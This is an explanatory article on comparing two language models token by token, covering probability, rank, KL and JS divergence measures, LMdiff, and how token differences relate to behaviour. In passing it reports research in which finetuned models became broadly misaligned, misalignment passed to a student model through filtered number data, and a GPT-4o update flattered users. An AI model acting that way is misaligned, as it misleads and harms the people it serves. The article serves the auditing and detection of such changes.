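# Comparing Two Language Models Token by Token to Form Hypotheses About Their Behaviour

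## What is compared, and why

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Token-by-token comparison runs the same text through two such models and finds where their probabilities differ. Usually the models are related. One may be a retrained version of the other, a smaller imitation of it, or a larger model from the same family. Researchers use the comparison to form hypotheses about how the models' behaviour differs, especially in ways that nobody thought to test for. The practice took shape with LMdiff, a visual tool that colours each word of a text by how much two models disagree about it. *LMDIFF* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) presented the tool as an aid to forming such hypotheses. The practice is now part of a wider field called *model diffing*, which includes any method of finding what changed between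 two models, from their outputs or from their internals.

### From text to probabilities

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer ones are split into fragments. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens for one model that include the whole word "Cake" and the fragments "cript" and "PLICATION". All the tokens a model can use make up its vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

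Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's *logit*. It can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. A formula, the *softmax*, turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The resulting probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them.

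The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Two more quantities come straight out of this list. A token's *rank* is its place when all tokens stand in order of probability, so "all" has rank 1 and "the" has rank 2. *Entropy* measures how spread out the distribution is:

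$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The entropy for the four words is about 1.75 bits. The maximum for four words is 2 bits, when all are equally probable, and the minimum is zero, when one word has all the probability. High entropy means that the probability is spread over many continuations.

Jurafsky and Martin also show that doubling all four logits changes the probabilities to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. If these came from a second model, every rank would agree with the first model's, but the entropy would be lower, at about 1.34 bits. The models' probabilities would differ clearly if the text continued with "all" (0.44 and 0.59) but would be nearly equal if it continued with "the" (0.33 and 0.32), even though the distributions differ by the same amount in both cases. The apparent difference therefore depends a good deal on what one measures. Strobelt and colleagues gave this sensitivity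 to the scale of the logits as their reason for recording ranks as well as probabilities.

### Scoring a text the model did not write

To generate text, software picks a token from a language model's next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model can also be run on a finished text, without picking any tokens. One gives it the first token and records the probability it assigns to the actual second token, then gives it the first two and records the probability of the actual third, and so on to the end. Each step uses the real text so far, whichever token the model ranked highest at the step before. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same procedure as part of training, where it is called *teacher forcing*. Running it on a finished text gives a probability, a rank and an entropy for every position after the first, in a text that the model had no part in writing.

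The idea predates today's language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess each letter of an unfamiliar passage until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses, which is the letter's rank in that person's predictions. In one run of 102 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight. Shannon remarked that an exact twin of the subject would make the same guesses, and so could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. Two slightly different guessers would produce lists that agree in most places, and the places where the lists disagree are clues to how the guessers differ.

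In a *shared-text comparison*, two language models score the same text. Both have the same preceding tokens at each position, so any difference in their output comes from the models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies in this way.

When each model writes its own text, a difference between their probabilities at the same position can come from the text as well as from the models. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026), a tool for close reading in the humanities, sends one prompt to two models and colours each reply by the probabilities of its tokens. In Berry's example, a question about an essay by Italo Calvino, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the 26th token of its reply a probability of 11.76%, with an entropy of 2.315 bits. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its own 26th token 49.27%, with 1.567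 bits. These figures don't show that GPT-4o was the more certain model, because the replies were different texts. The tool counted 281 positions with different tokens, and the shorter reply had fewer than 300 tokens. The gap at position 26 therefore mixes a difference between the models with a difference between the sentences they were in the middle of. This hardly matters for Berry's purpose of reading two texts side by side, but it matters a lot for finding out what separates two models. Using a shared text removes the problem, though neither model might ever have written that text, so some of the differences may appear in contexts that rarely come up in use.

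### Three kinds of pair

The pairs that people compare differ by finetuning, by distillation or by size.

Finetuning is further training on chosen data or rewards. It turns a *base model* into a *finetuned model*. Researchers compare the two to find out what changed besides what the trainers meant to change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned models to write insecure computer code. The finetuned models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, even claiming that humans should be enslaved. Experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Most side effects are less dramatic and harder to find. Kocher and colleagues point out that a change may appear only in rare contexts, and that an auditor who does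 not know the context has to search for it.

A *distilled model* learns to imitate the outputs of another model, usually a larger one. The usual example in the early work is DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. Comparing the two models is a way to look for what the copy lost, and also for what it picked up that nobody intended to pass on. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned "teacher", meaning one with harmful tendencies its makers would not want in a product. They had the teacher generate sequences of numbers, removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a human reader would see only numbers in its training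 data.

In pairs that differ in size, neither model is derived from the other. A developer trains the same design with more or fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the larger version nearly always predicts text better on average. The average does not show where the improvement lies. It might be spread thinly over every sentence, or it might be concentrated in names, dates and sums, with no gain on ordinary prose. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the small model because it is cheaper to run.

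### What benchmark scores leave open

The usual way to compare two models is to run both on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The scores are useful and often enough, but a benchmark covers only what its designers thought to test, and the questions above are all about things nobody anticipated.

The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, which flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the results of its evaluations and of a small trial with real users had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update.

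Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) applies an idea from software engineering. A programmer reviewing an update to a million lines of code uses a "diff" tool to find the 50 lines that changed, and reads only those. Anthropic suggests that comparing the old and new GPT-4o might have flagged the sycophancy before release. This is a conjecture, because Anthropic had not yet applied its method to frontier models. The method works on the models' internals rather than on token probabilities.

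Even on subjects that a benchmark covers, the score can stay nearly the same while the model changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models with quantized copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

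Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues traced this to questions where the model's two best options have almost the same probability. A small disturbance is enough to swap those options, and the model is more often wrong on these questions to begin with, so wrong answers changed roughly twice as often as right ones. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes has about one chance in three of becoming right. The number of changes in each direction is therefore about even, and the score hardly moves.

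Perplexity, the standard summary of how well a model predicts a text, has the same weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a drop in one token's probability can offset a rise in another's, and the changes are then visible only in the probabilities of the individual tokens.

A benchmark also does little to distinguish models once many of them score near the top, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

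Comparing two models on a shared text requires no test questions, because each token already tests how well the models predict what the author wrote next. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model finetuned on code and another finetuned on mathematics both score the string "i=i+1". The code model assigns it a high probability because it is a routine way to add one to a variable, while the mathematics model assigns it a low probability because it is false as an equation.

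Someone still has to choose the texts, and two models that agree on all of them may differ on others. Liu and colleagues argue that benchmarks cover a limited range of angles, with a limited number of inputs for each. A large and mixed *reference corpus*, the collection of texts on which the two models are compared, eases both limits considerably but does not remove them.

### From GLTR to LMdiff

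Colouring text by a model's predictions predates the two-model comparison and was first used to help readers spot machine-written text. *GLTR* (Giant Language model Test Room; Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) scores a text with a single model and colours each word by its rank in the model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. This helps because text generators mostly choose high-ranked words, while people choose lower-ranked ones more often. A passage from GPT-2 comes out almost entirely green and yellow, while a *New York Times* article has red and purple scattered through it. In the paper's samples, human writers used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did.

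They tried the tool on 35 students in a university language-processing class. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then five with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2%, barely above chance, to 72.3%. The coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain. Even so, students with no training in detection and 90 seconds to decide could use token ranks when these were shown in colour.

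Two of GLTR's three makers, Hendrik Strobelt and Sebastian Gehrmann, then worked with Benjamin Hoover and Arvind Satyanarayan to add a second model. They demonstrated the result, *LMdiff*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and published the full paper at the EMNLP conference in 2021. The 2020 abstract gives the example of finding which parts of a specialised text a finetuned model captures better than the general model it came from. LMdiff colours each word by which of the two models gave it the higher probability or the better rank, and it searches whole corpora for the texts on which the models differ most.

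Adding a second model also changed how readers use the colours. GLTR's colours help them judge whether a machine wrote a text, while readers of LMdiff may start without a question and hope the colours suggest one. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's findings are anecdotal. It cannot establish, for instance, which model is better at a given task, because that requires statistics.

This kind of comparison has five steps. The first is to measure the difference between the models at each token, either by subtracting one model's probability or rank for the token from the other's, or by comparing their whole distributions with a quantity such as KL divergence. The second is to display the differences on the text. The third is to select which texts to read, because nobody can read a corpus of millions of tokens. In the fourth, a person, or nowadays another language model, uses those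 texts to form a hypothesis about how the two models behave. The fifth, and the easiest to skip, is to test that hypothesis. Suppose that in ten letters to customers, a finetuned model gives every exclamation mark a higher probability than its base model does. Finetuning may have made the model gushing, or the finetuning data may just have contained a lot of exclamation marks, and the model's replies are as sober as before. The ten letters fit both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires looking at what the two models write.

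## How to measure the difference at one token

Some measures of the difference at one position use only the token that actually comes next, while others compare the two models' whole next-token distributions. These measures can give very different results, as a small example shows.

Suppose a text begins "The soup was", and the vocabulary has only four words. Model A, the base model, gives "hot" a probability of 0.50, "good" 0.30, "cold" 0.15 and "salty" 0.05. Model B, its finetuned version, gives "hot" 0.30 and "good" 0.50, and the other two are unchanged. Differences below are B minus A, so a positive number means B gives the word more probability.

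### The word that actually comes next

The simplest measure subtracts one model's probability for the next token from the other's. The difference is +0.20 if the next token is "good" and −0.20 if it is "hot". This number is easy to read and always lies between −1 and 1. But if the next token is "cold", the difference is zero, which doesn't show that the two models have different most likely next tokens.

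Subtraction also hides changes in small probabilities. A word that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 gains 0.01, and so does a word that goes from 0.500 to 0.510, yet the first has become eleven times as likely and the second has hardly moved. The *log ratio* separates them:

$$\ln\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} = \ln p_B(x) - \ln p_A(x)$$

The log ratio for "good" is ln(0.50/0.30), or 0.51. For "hot" it is −0.51, and for "cold" it is still zero. Doubling a word's probability gives 0.69 and multiplying it by ten gives 2.3, whatever the starting probability.

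Adding up the log ratios over a whole text gives the logarithm of how many times likelier the text is under B than under A. Their average per token is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' perplexities, so one can trace a difference in perplexity back to the words that caused it. The drawback is that a log ratio has no upper limit, and some of the largest values come from words to which both models assign very low probability.

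### Ranks and the effect of temperature

The difference in rank depends only on the order of the tokens, not on their probabilities. "Good" is second in A's list and first in B's, so its rank differs by one.

Strobelt and colleagues included ranks in LMdiff because they were concerned about the scale of the logits, which affects probabilities but not ranks. Software that generates text usually sets this scale by dividing every logit by a number called the *temperature*. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the logits, and changes model A's probabilities to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. "Hot" gains 0.18, almost as much as "good" gained in the swap, but its rank doesn't change.

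Strobelt and colleagues note that probabilities remain comparable if both models use the same scale. This is easy to set in the software, but it isn't enough, because training can leave one model with larger logits than the other, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A finetuned model that had only become more confident in all its predictions would show differences in probability at many tokens but no differences in rank.

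A change that leaves the ranking of tokens intact can still damage the writing. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At each position they compared the model's distribution before and after temperature was applied. The top-ranked token was always the same in both, and a comparison by rank alone would have found no problem at any position. But at 1.5, the number of tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability rose from about one to about 131, and the writing became incoherent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the three answers to each prompt for creativity, with a penalty for incoherence. GPT-4o put the answer written at 1.5 last for 499 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all 500.

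A second weakness of ranks is that they count all places alike. Strobelt and colleagues give the example of a token with rank 1 in one model and rank 5 in the other. That gap matters more than one between ranks 44 and 60, but subtraction gives 4 for the first and 16 for the second. They therefore *clamp* ranks at 50, treating any lower rank as 50, which shrinks the second gap from 16 to 6.

That is still more than 4, so clamping doesn't put their own example in the right order. It does remove the very large gaps far down the list, where a token can move thousands of places without either model being at all likely to produce it. Subtracting the logarithms of the ranks would fix both problems, since it gives 1.6 for ranks 1 and 5 and only 0.3 for ranks 44 and 60. Clamping also gives a difference of zero when a rare name is at rank 60 in one model and rank 9,000 in the other, even though the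 second model may well have lost a piece of knowledge.

A token's rise in rank can also mean little when a model is confident. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one trained version, some tokens rose to third place from far down the base model's list. The authors warn that these tokens may have little probability, because that version put most of its probability on its top one or two tokens.

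Rank and probability can agree. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both rank differences and KL divergence to compare finetuned models with their base model. To get the rank differences, they had each finetuned model write a text, scored the same tokens with the base model, and subtracted the ranks. By both measures, the models trained by reinforcement learning were closer to the base than those trained on worked solutions. When one model is much closer to the base than another, the choice of measure may not affect which comes out closer.

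### Comparing the two top tens

LMdiff also counts how many tokens in one model's top ten are missing from the other's. This count doesn't depend on which word comes next in the text, so it can reveal a difference even where both models rated that word equally. The count is easy to check by printing the two lists side by side.

The count ignores order within the list, so it is zero in the soup example even though the top token has changed. Some researchers therefore record separately whether the top token has changed. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the *top-1 flip rate*, which is the share of cases where the top token has changed, alongside a measure of how far the order of the leading tokens has changed. If the software always picks the top token, the output at that position changes only when the top token does.

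The count can also be large when nothing important has changed. If both models give a probability of 0.999 to the same token, the other nine tokens in each top ten share at most 0.001. All nine could differ, and each model would still write the same token 999 times in a thousand on average.

### KL divergence and JS divergence

KL divergence takes the log ratio of every token in the vocabulary and averages them, weighting each by its probability under one of the models:

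$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,A) = \sum_{v} p_B(v)\,\ln\frac{p_B(v)}{p_A(v)}$$

In the soup example, "good" contributes 0.50 × 0.51, "hot" contributes 0.30 × (−0.51), and the other two words contribute nothing. The total is about 0.102 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the average log ratio when the next word is sampled from model B. This average is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

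Because the weights come from one model, the order of the two models matters. It makes no difference in the soup example, where B is a mirror image of A and both directions give 0.102. But if finetuning raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and scales everything else down in proportion, KL(B‖A) is 2.76 nats and KL(A‖B) is only 0.69. KL(B‖A) is larger because it averages over what B would write, and half the time B would write the token that was very unlikely under A. KL(A‖B) averages over what A would write, which is almost never that token, so it mostly reflects the halving of everything else. KL(B‖A) is therefore the better guide to which tokens finetuning has made more likely, and KL(A‖B) to which it has made less likely.

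If B gives zero probability to a token that A might produce, KL(A‖B) is infinite. Parupudi and colleagues point out that this happens when A is a model's ordinary distribution and B is the same model at temperature zero, where the top token gets all the probability.

JS divergence avoids both the choice of direction and the infinities by comparing each model with the average of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)$$

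For the soup, M is 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the JS divergence is about 0.025 nats. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, which is reached only when no token has a nonzero probability under both models. If a fair coin toss picks one of the models and that model chooses a token, the JS divergence is the average amount of information the token gives about which model was picked. In the soup example, this is less than 4% of the information needed to be certain.

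Neither KL nor JS divergence distinguishes a change in the top-ranked token from a change in confidence. Halving model A's temperature keeps every token's rank the same, but it produces a KL divergence of 0.134 from the original to the sharpened distribution and a JS divergence of 0.027. Both values are slightly higher than those for the swap.

### The arguments for and against KL

LMdiff tried KL divergence but left it out of the final interface, explaining only in a footnote that the numbers were too hard to interpret. This is a reasonable objection for a tool that people read by eye. A reader can understand +0.20 beside "good", but can't easily tell whether 0.102 nats is large or small. KL divergence also has no sign, so it can't show which model favours the word on the page.

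Meng and colleagues instead wanted to compute a divergence at every position of many long answers and then summarise the results. They chose JS for three reasons: it is symmetric, so nobody has to choose a direction; it is bounded, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average; and it stays defined when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other model could produce.

The last reason mattered because they worked mainly with truncated distributions. Their software generated text by *top-p sampling* with p = 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.7, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. They applied the same cut before measuring, to compare what each model could have written. One model often keeps a token that the other discards, and KL divergence may then be undefined.

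The cut can greatly change the divergence at a single position. Suppose A gives "hot" 0.71 and "good" 0.25, B gives them 0.69 and 0.27, and the remaining 0.04 is the same in both. The JS divergence is about 0.0003. After the cut, A keeps only "hot", while B keeps both words because "hot" alone falls short of 0.7, and their probabilities are rescaled to 0.72 and 0.28. The JS divergence rises to 0.109. In much of their analysis, Meng and colleagues count any position above 0.1 as high-divergence, so this difference of two percentage points would qualify.

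Under that sampling rule, A would always write "hot" and B would write "good" more than a quarter of the time, so the number isn't exactly wrong, but it reflects the sampling rule as well as the models. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, and the great majority of positions still had a divergence near zero. Their overall finding therefore doesn't depend on the cut-off. For reading a single passage, the full distributions are better where they are available.

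Storing 150,000 probabilities for each position takes a lot of memory, so often they aren't all saved. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality* merges the two models' top 20, 50 or 100 tokens and computes the divergence on the merged set. *LESS Is More* (2026), which compares successive steps of one model rather than two models, also merges the top tokens but groups all the others into a single bin. The bin is useful because without it, one model could have much more probability outside the merged set than the other, and rescaling would hide the difference.

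*LESS Is More* adds a practical argument for JS, that its bounded scale makes it easier to use one threshold across positions, models and tasks. One threshold may still not be enough. When Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between models at positions of high divergence, they used thresholds from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the models, the problems and the direction of the swap.

One advantage of KL is that it adds up along a text. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over prefixes that the first model would write. Meng and colleagues include a proof and show that JS has no such simple sum. The exact formula for JS replaces the even mixture of the two models at each position with one weighted by how likely each model was to have written the text so far.

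KL can also be estimated from the sampled tokens alone, without the full list of probabilities. Meng and colleagues did this when they wanted to use divergence during training and went back to KL, which fitted existing software. If *r* is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the estimate is *r* − ln *r* − 1. In the soup example, with model A choosing the word, this gives 0.11 for "hot", 0.16 for "good" and zero for the other two. Weighted by A's probabilities, the average is 0.102, exactly the KL divergence. The method works only on text that the first model has sampled. On other text, such as a newspaper article, the average log ratio shows which model predicts the text better, but it isn't a KL divergence.

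The strongest evidence for KL comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different distributions solved the task equally well. They tested how well different distances between the old and new models, measured on the new task, explained the loss of accuracy on clothing. KL weighted by the old model explained 96% of the variation, and KL weighted by the new model explained 93%. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, explained 80%, and the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities explained 56%.

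They didn't test JS, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer KL to it. The link between KL and forgetting was weaker in their language-model experiments, where KL explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated KL from 100 examples and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting. It reports that a larger KL didn't necessarily go with more forgetting. A large KL is a fair warning sign that a model may have lost something, but it doesn't show what, and some large shifts are harmless.

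### A rare token that becomes a hundred times likelier

Suppose finetuning raises one token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand and lowers all the other probabilities very slightly to compensate. The token's log ratio is ln 100, or about 4.6, nine times that of "good" in the soup example. But KL divergence multiplies that 4.6 by the token's new probability, 0.0001. After allowing for the other tokens, KL(B‖A) is about 0.0004 nats, less than a two-hundredth of its value in the soup example.

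The table compares how "good" changes in the first case with how the rare token changes in the second. We assume that the rare token rises from rank 20,000 to rank 900 in a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Measure | "Good" goes from 0.30 to 0.50 | Rare token goes from 0.000001 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Log ratio | 0.51 | 4.6 |
| Places gained in rank | 1 | 19,100 |
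| Places gained, clamped at 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes in the top ten | 0 | 0 |
| KL(B‖A), in nats | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| JS, in nats | 0.025 | 0.00003 |

The low scores are right for most purposes, because a model that writes a word once in ten thousand tries instead of once in a million will still write something else nearly every time. But the rise may reflect what the model learned. If the token is "cake" and the text is about tax law, a hundredfold rise suggests that somebody trained the model on text about cakes, even though nobody reading its answers on tax law would notice.

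JS divergence depends just as heavily on the most probable tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared each model's predictions under two prompts. In the high-divergence samples that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JS divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. Keeping only the top 100 tokens therefore changes the JS divergence little, but it would leave out a token like the one in this example, which would be in neither model's top 100.

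### Logit differences

One way to look at the whole vocabulary without weighting it by probability is to subtract logits. Kocher and colleagues do this in Diff Mining, a method for finding out what a model was finetuned on. Logits are convenient because they come straight out of the model, but they aren't quite log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$z_v = \ln p(v) + \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{w} e^{z_w}$$

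and subtracting this equation for model A from the same equation for model B gives

$$z^B_v - z^A_v = \ln\frac{p_B(v)}{p_A(v)} + \left(\ln Z_B - \ln Z_A\right)$$

The logit difference is the log ratio plus a constant. The constant is the same for every token at a given position, because each Z is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but it varies between positions.

Suppose the constant is 2 after "The soup was". The logit differences are then 2.51 for "good", 2.00 for "cold" and "salty", and 1.49 for "hot". All four are positive, even though "hot" has become less likely and the probabilities of "cold" and "salty" haven't changed. The order is still correct. Kocher and colleagues point out that a method that uses only the order within each position gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities. This helps with models behind a commercial interface, since some providers return log-probabilities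 but not logits.

Logit differences are less reliable for comparing tokens at different positions, because the constant can change. If the constant at the next position is −1, a token there with a log ratio of 2 has a logit difference of 1. This is lower than the 1.49 for "hot", even though that token has become about seven times as likely and "hot" has become less likely.

The same problem affects any method that counts how often a logit difference is positive, as one variant of Diff Mining does. Kocher and colleagues compared a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes with its base model at 30,000 positions in ordinary web text. The logit of "cake" was higher in the finetuned model at 29,862 positions, and the average difference across all positions was 2.94. The logit of "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, was higher at 20,179 positions, with an average difference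 of 0.67. We can't conclude that "Applied" became more probable, because the constant alone could account for the 0.67.

This doubt doesn't apply to the gap between the two averages. Both averages cover the same 30,000 positions and include the same constants, which cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The difference is 2.27, so "cake" became about ten times as likely relative to "Applied". For the same reason, the constants can't change how tokens rank by average logit difference. Kocher and colleagues found that simple averages gave noisy results or none, and that noise must come from something other than the constants.

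Subtracting log-probabilities instead of logits removes the constant. It also makes each token's log ratio depend on the other tokens' logits, because probabilities must add up to 1. When one token gains a lot of probability, the log ratios of the others fall on average, even if their logits haven't changed. In the earlier case of a token that rose from 0.001 to 0.5, every other token has a log ratio of −0.69, though finetuning may not have changed any of their logits.

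### Which measure for which question

The difference in probability is easy to understand at a glance, so it suits a person reading a page to see where two models differ. The clamped rank beside it shows whether a change is only in confidence. The log ratio is the natural choice for finding out which model predicts a certain author or subject better, because its average over the texts measures this directly and its individual values show which words were responsible.

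Finding where two models would have written different things, whatever the author wrote next, requires comparing their whole next-token distributions. JS divergence is the safer default for searching a large collection of texts, especially when the lists of token probabilities are truncated, and checking whether the top token has changed helps to sort the results. KL divergence is better for measuring how much training has changed a model overall, because its per-token values can be summed over a text. Anyone reporting KL divergence has to state its direction.

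All measures weighted by probability are poor choices for finding out what a model was trained on, because the evidence may lie in tokens that neither model is likely to write. Log ratios or logit differences across the full vocabulary can rank these tokens highly, but they also do this for many tokens whose logits have drifted for no interesting reason. A single position isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so this search relies on finding the same tokens near the top of the ranking at many unrelated positions.

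## How token differences relate to differences in behaviour

A measure such as KL divergence describes one position in a text, but people who compare models usually want to know about behaviour, such as whether a new version refuses more requests or flatters its users. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. A model's next-token distributions, together with the rule for sampling from them, fix how likely it is to write any given response.
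2. Two models that behave differently must therefore differ at some token in some context.
3. A reader can find those tokens.
4. The reader can infer the behaviour from them.

Language models generate text one token at a time, so if two models behave differently, their tokens must differ somewhere. Whether a reader can find these differences and tell what they mean depends on the models and the texts.

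### Why a difference in behaviour must appear in the tokens

Software generates a response by drawing one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P_A(x) = \prod_{t} p_A(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the prompt. The last token is a marker that ends the response, so the formula covers responses of every length. It uses the probabilities after the software has applied its sampling rule.

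If two models have the same next-token distributions in every context, and run with the same prompt and the same rule for choosing tokens, they are equally likely to write any given response. Changing the prompt or the rule can change behaviour even when the model stays the same. For example, a company can make a chatbot wordier by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Comparing the model before and after the edit, without those instructions, would show no difference.

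KL divergence adds up along a text, and the rule behind this, the *chain rule*, puts a number on the connection:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_A\,\|\,P_B) &= \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_A}\left[\ln\frac{P_A(x)}{P_B(x)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_A}\left[\sum_t \ln\frac{p_A(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_B(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right] \\
&= \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P_A}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_B(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]
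\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of KL divergence, applied to whole responses. The logarithm turns each product into a sum, which gives the second line. The third line comes from holding the text before position $t$ fixed and averaging over the next token alone. This average log ratio is the KL divergence at position $t$, which is then averaged over the texts that model A would write before that position. To handle responses of different lengths, the proof in *Sparse but Critical* has both models repeat the end marker forever once it has appeared, which adds only zeros to the sum.

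No term in the sum can be negative. If the models assign different probabilities to even one response, the left side is above zero, so at least one term on the right is too. The two next-token distributions must therefore differ after some text that model A might write.

Two models' raw distributions can differ even when the models behave the same. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 will both write "Paris".

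If two models have different distributions over responses, the chain rule implies that their next-token distributions differ at some position, but it doesn't identify which one. Checking every possible text is infeasible, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10<sup>47</sup> of them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the divergence between two neural language models can't feasibly be computed exactly, so people estimate it from responses sampled from the first model. The simplest estimate averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each sampled response. This is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL divergence can't be. Amini and colleagues instead compute the full KL divergence between the next-token distributions at each position of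 the sampled responses and add these up. They prove that this estimate is never noisier than the simple one.

### One decisive token in a response of 300

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a business plan and gets a 300-token response. Model A opens with "Great" with probability 0.6 and "Unfortunately" with probability 0.4, while Model B has these probabilities reversed. Both models praise the plan after "Great" and criticise it after "Unfortunately". After either opening, the two models have identical distributions at every later position.

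A praises the plan in 60 conversations out of 100 and B in 40, so replacing one with the other changes the kind of answer in a fifth of cases. The mean KL divergence per token is still close to zero. At the first token, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08 nats. The other 299 positions add nothing, so this is also the total, and the mean per token is about 0.0003 nats.

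The simple estimate could easily miss this. Each response has a log ratio of either +0.41 or −0.41, depending on its opening, and the average over 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.04, half the size of the quantity being estimated. The method of Amini and colleagues gives the exact answer from one response because it uses the probabilities of both possible first tokens, not just the one sampled.

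Real models have decisive tokens too. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for them in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), using answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to a few dozen questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they tried the likely alternative tokens, let the model continue 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. On one question about an actress, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" partway through its first step of reasoning. After that, the most likely final answer was Mia Sara, which was wrong.

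Some decisive tokens looked trivial. In one maths problem, the leading answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or "by" at one point. The frequency of abrupt changes varied a lot with the task. The researchers found at least one in 63% of answers when the model had to join the last letters of four names, in 27% when it had to solve school maths problems, and in none when it had to track a coin being flipped.

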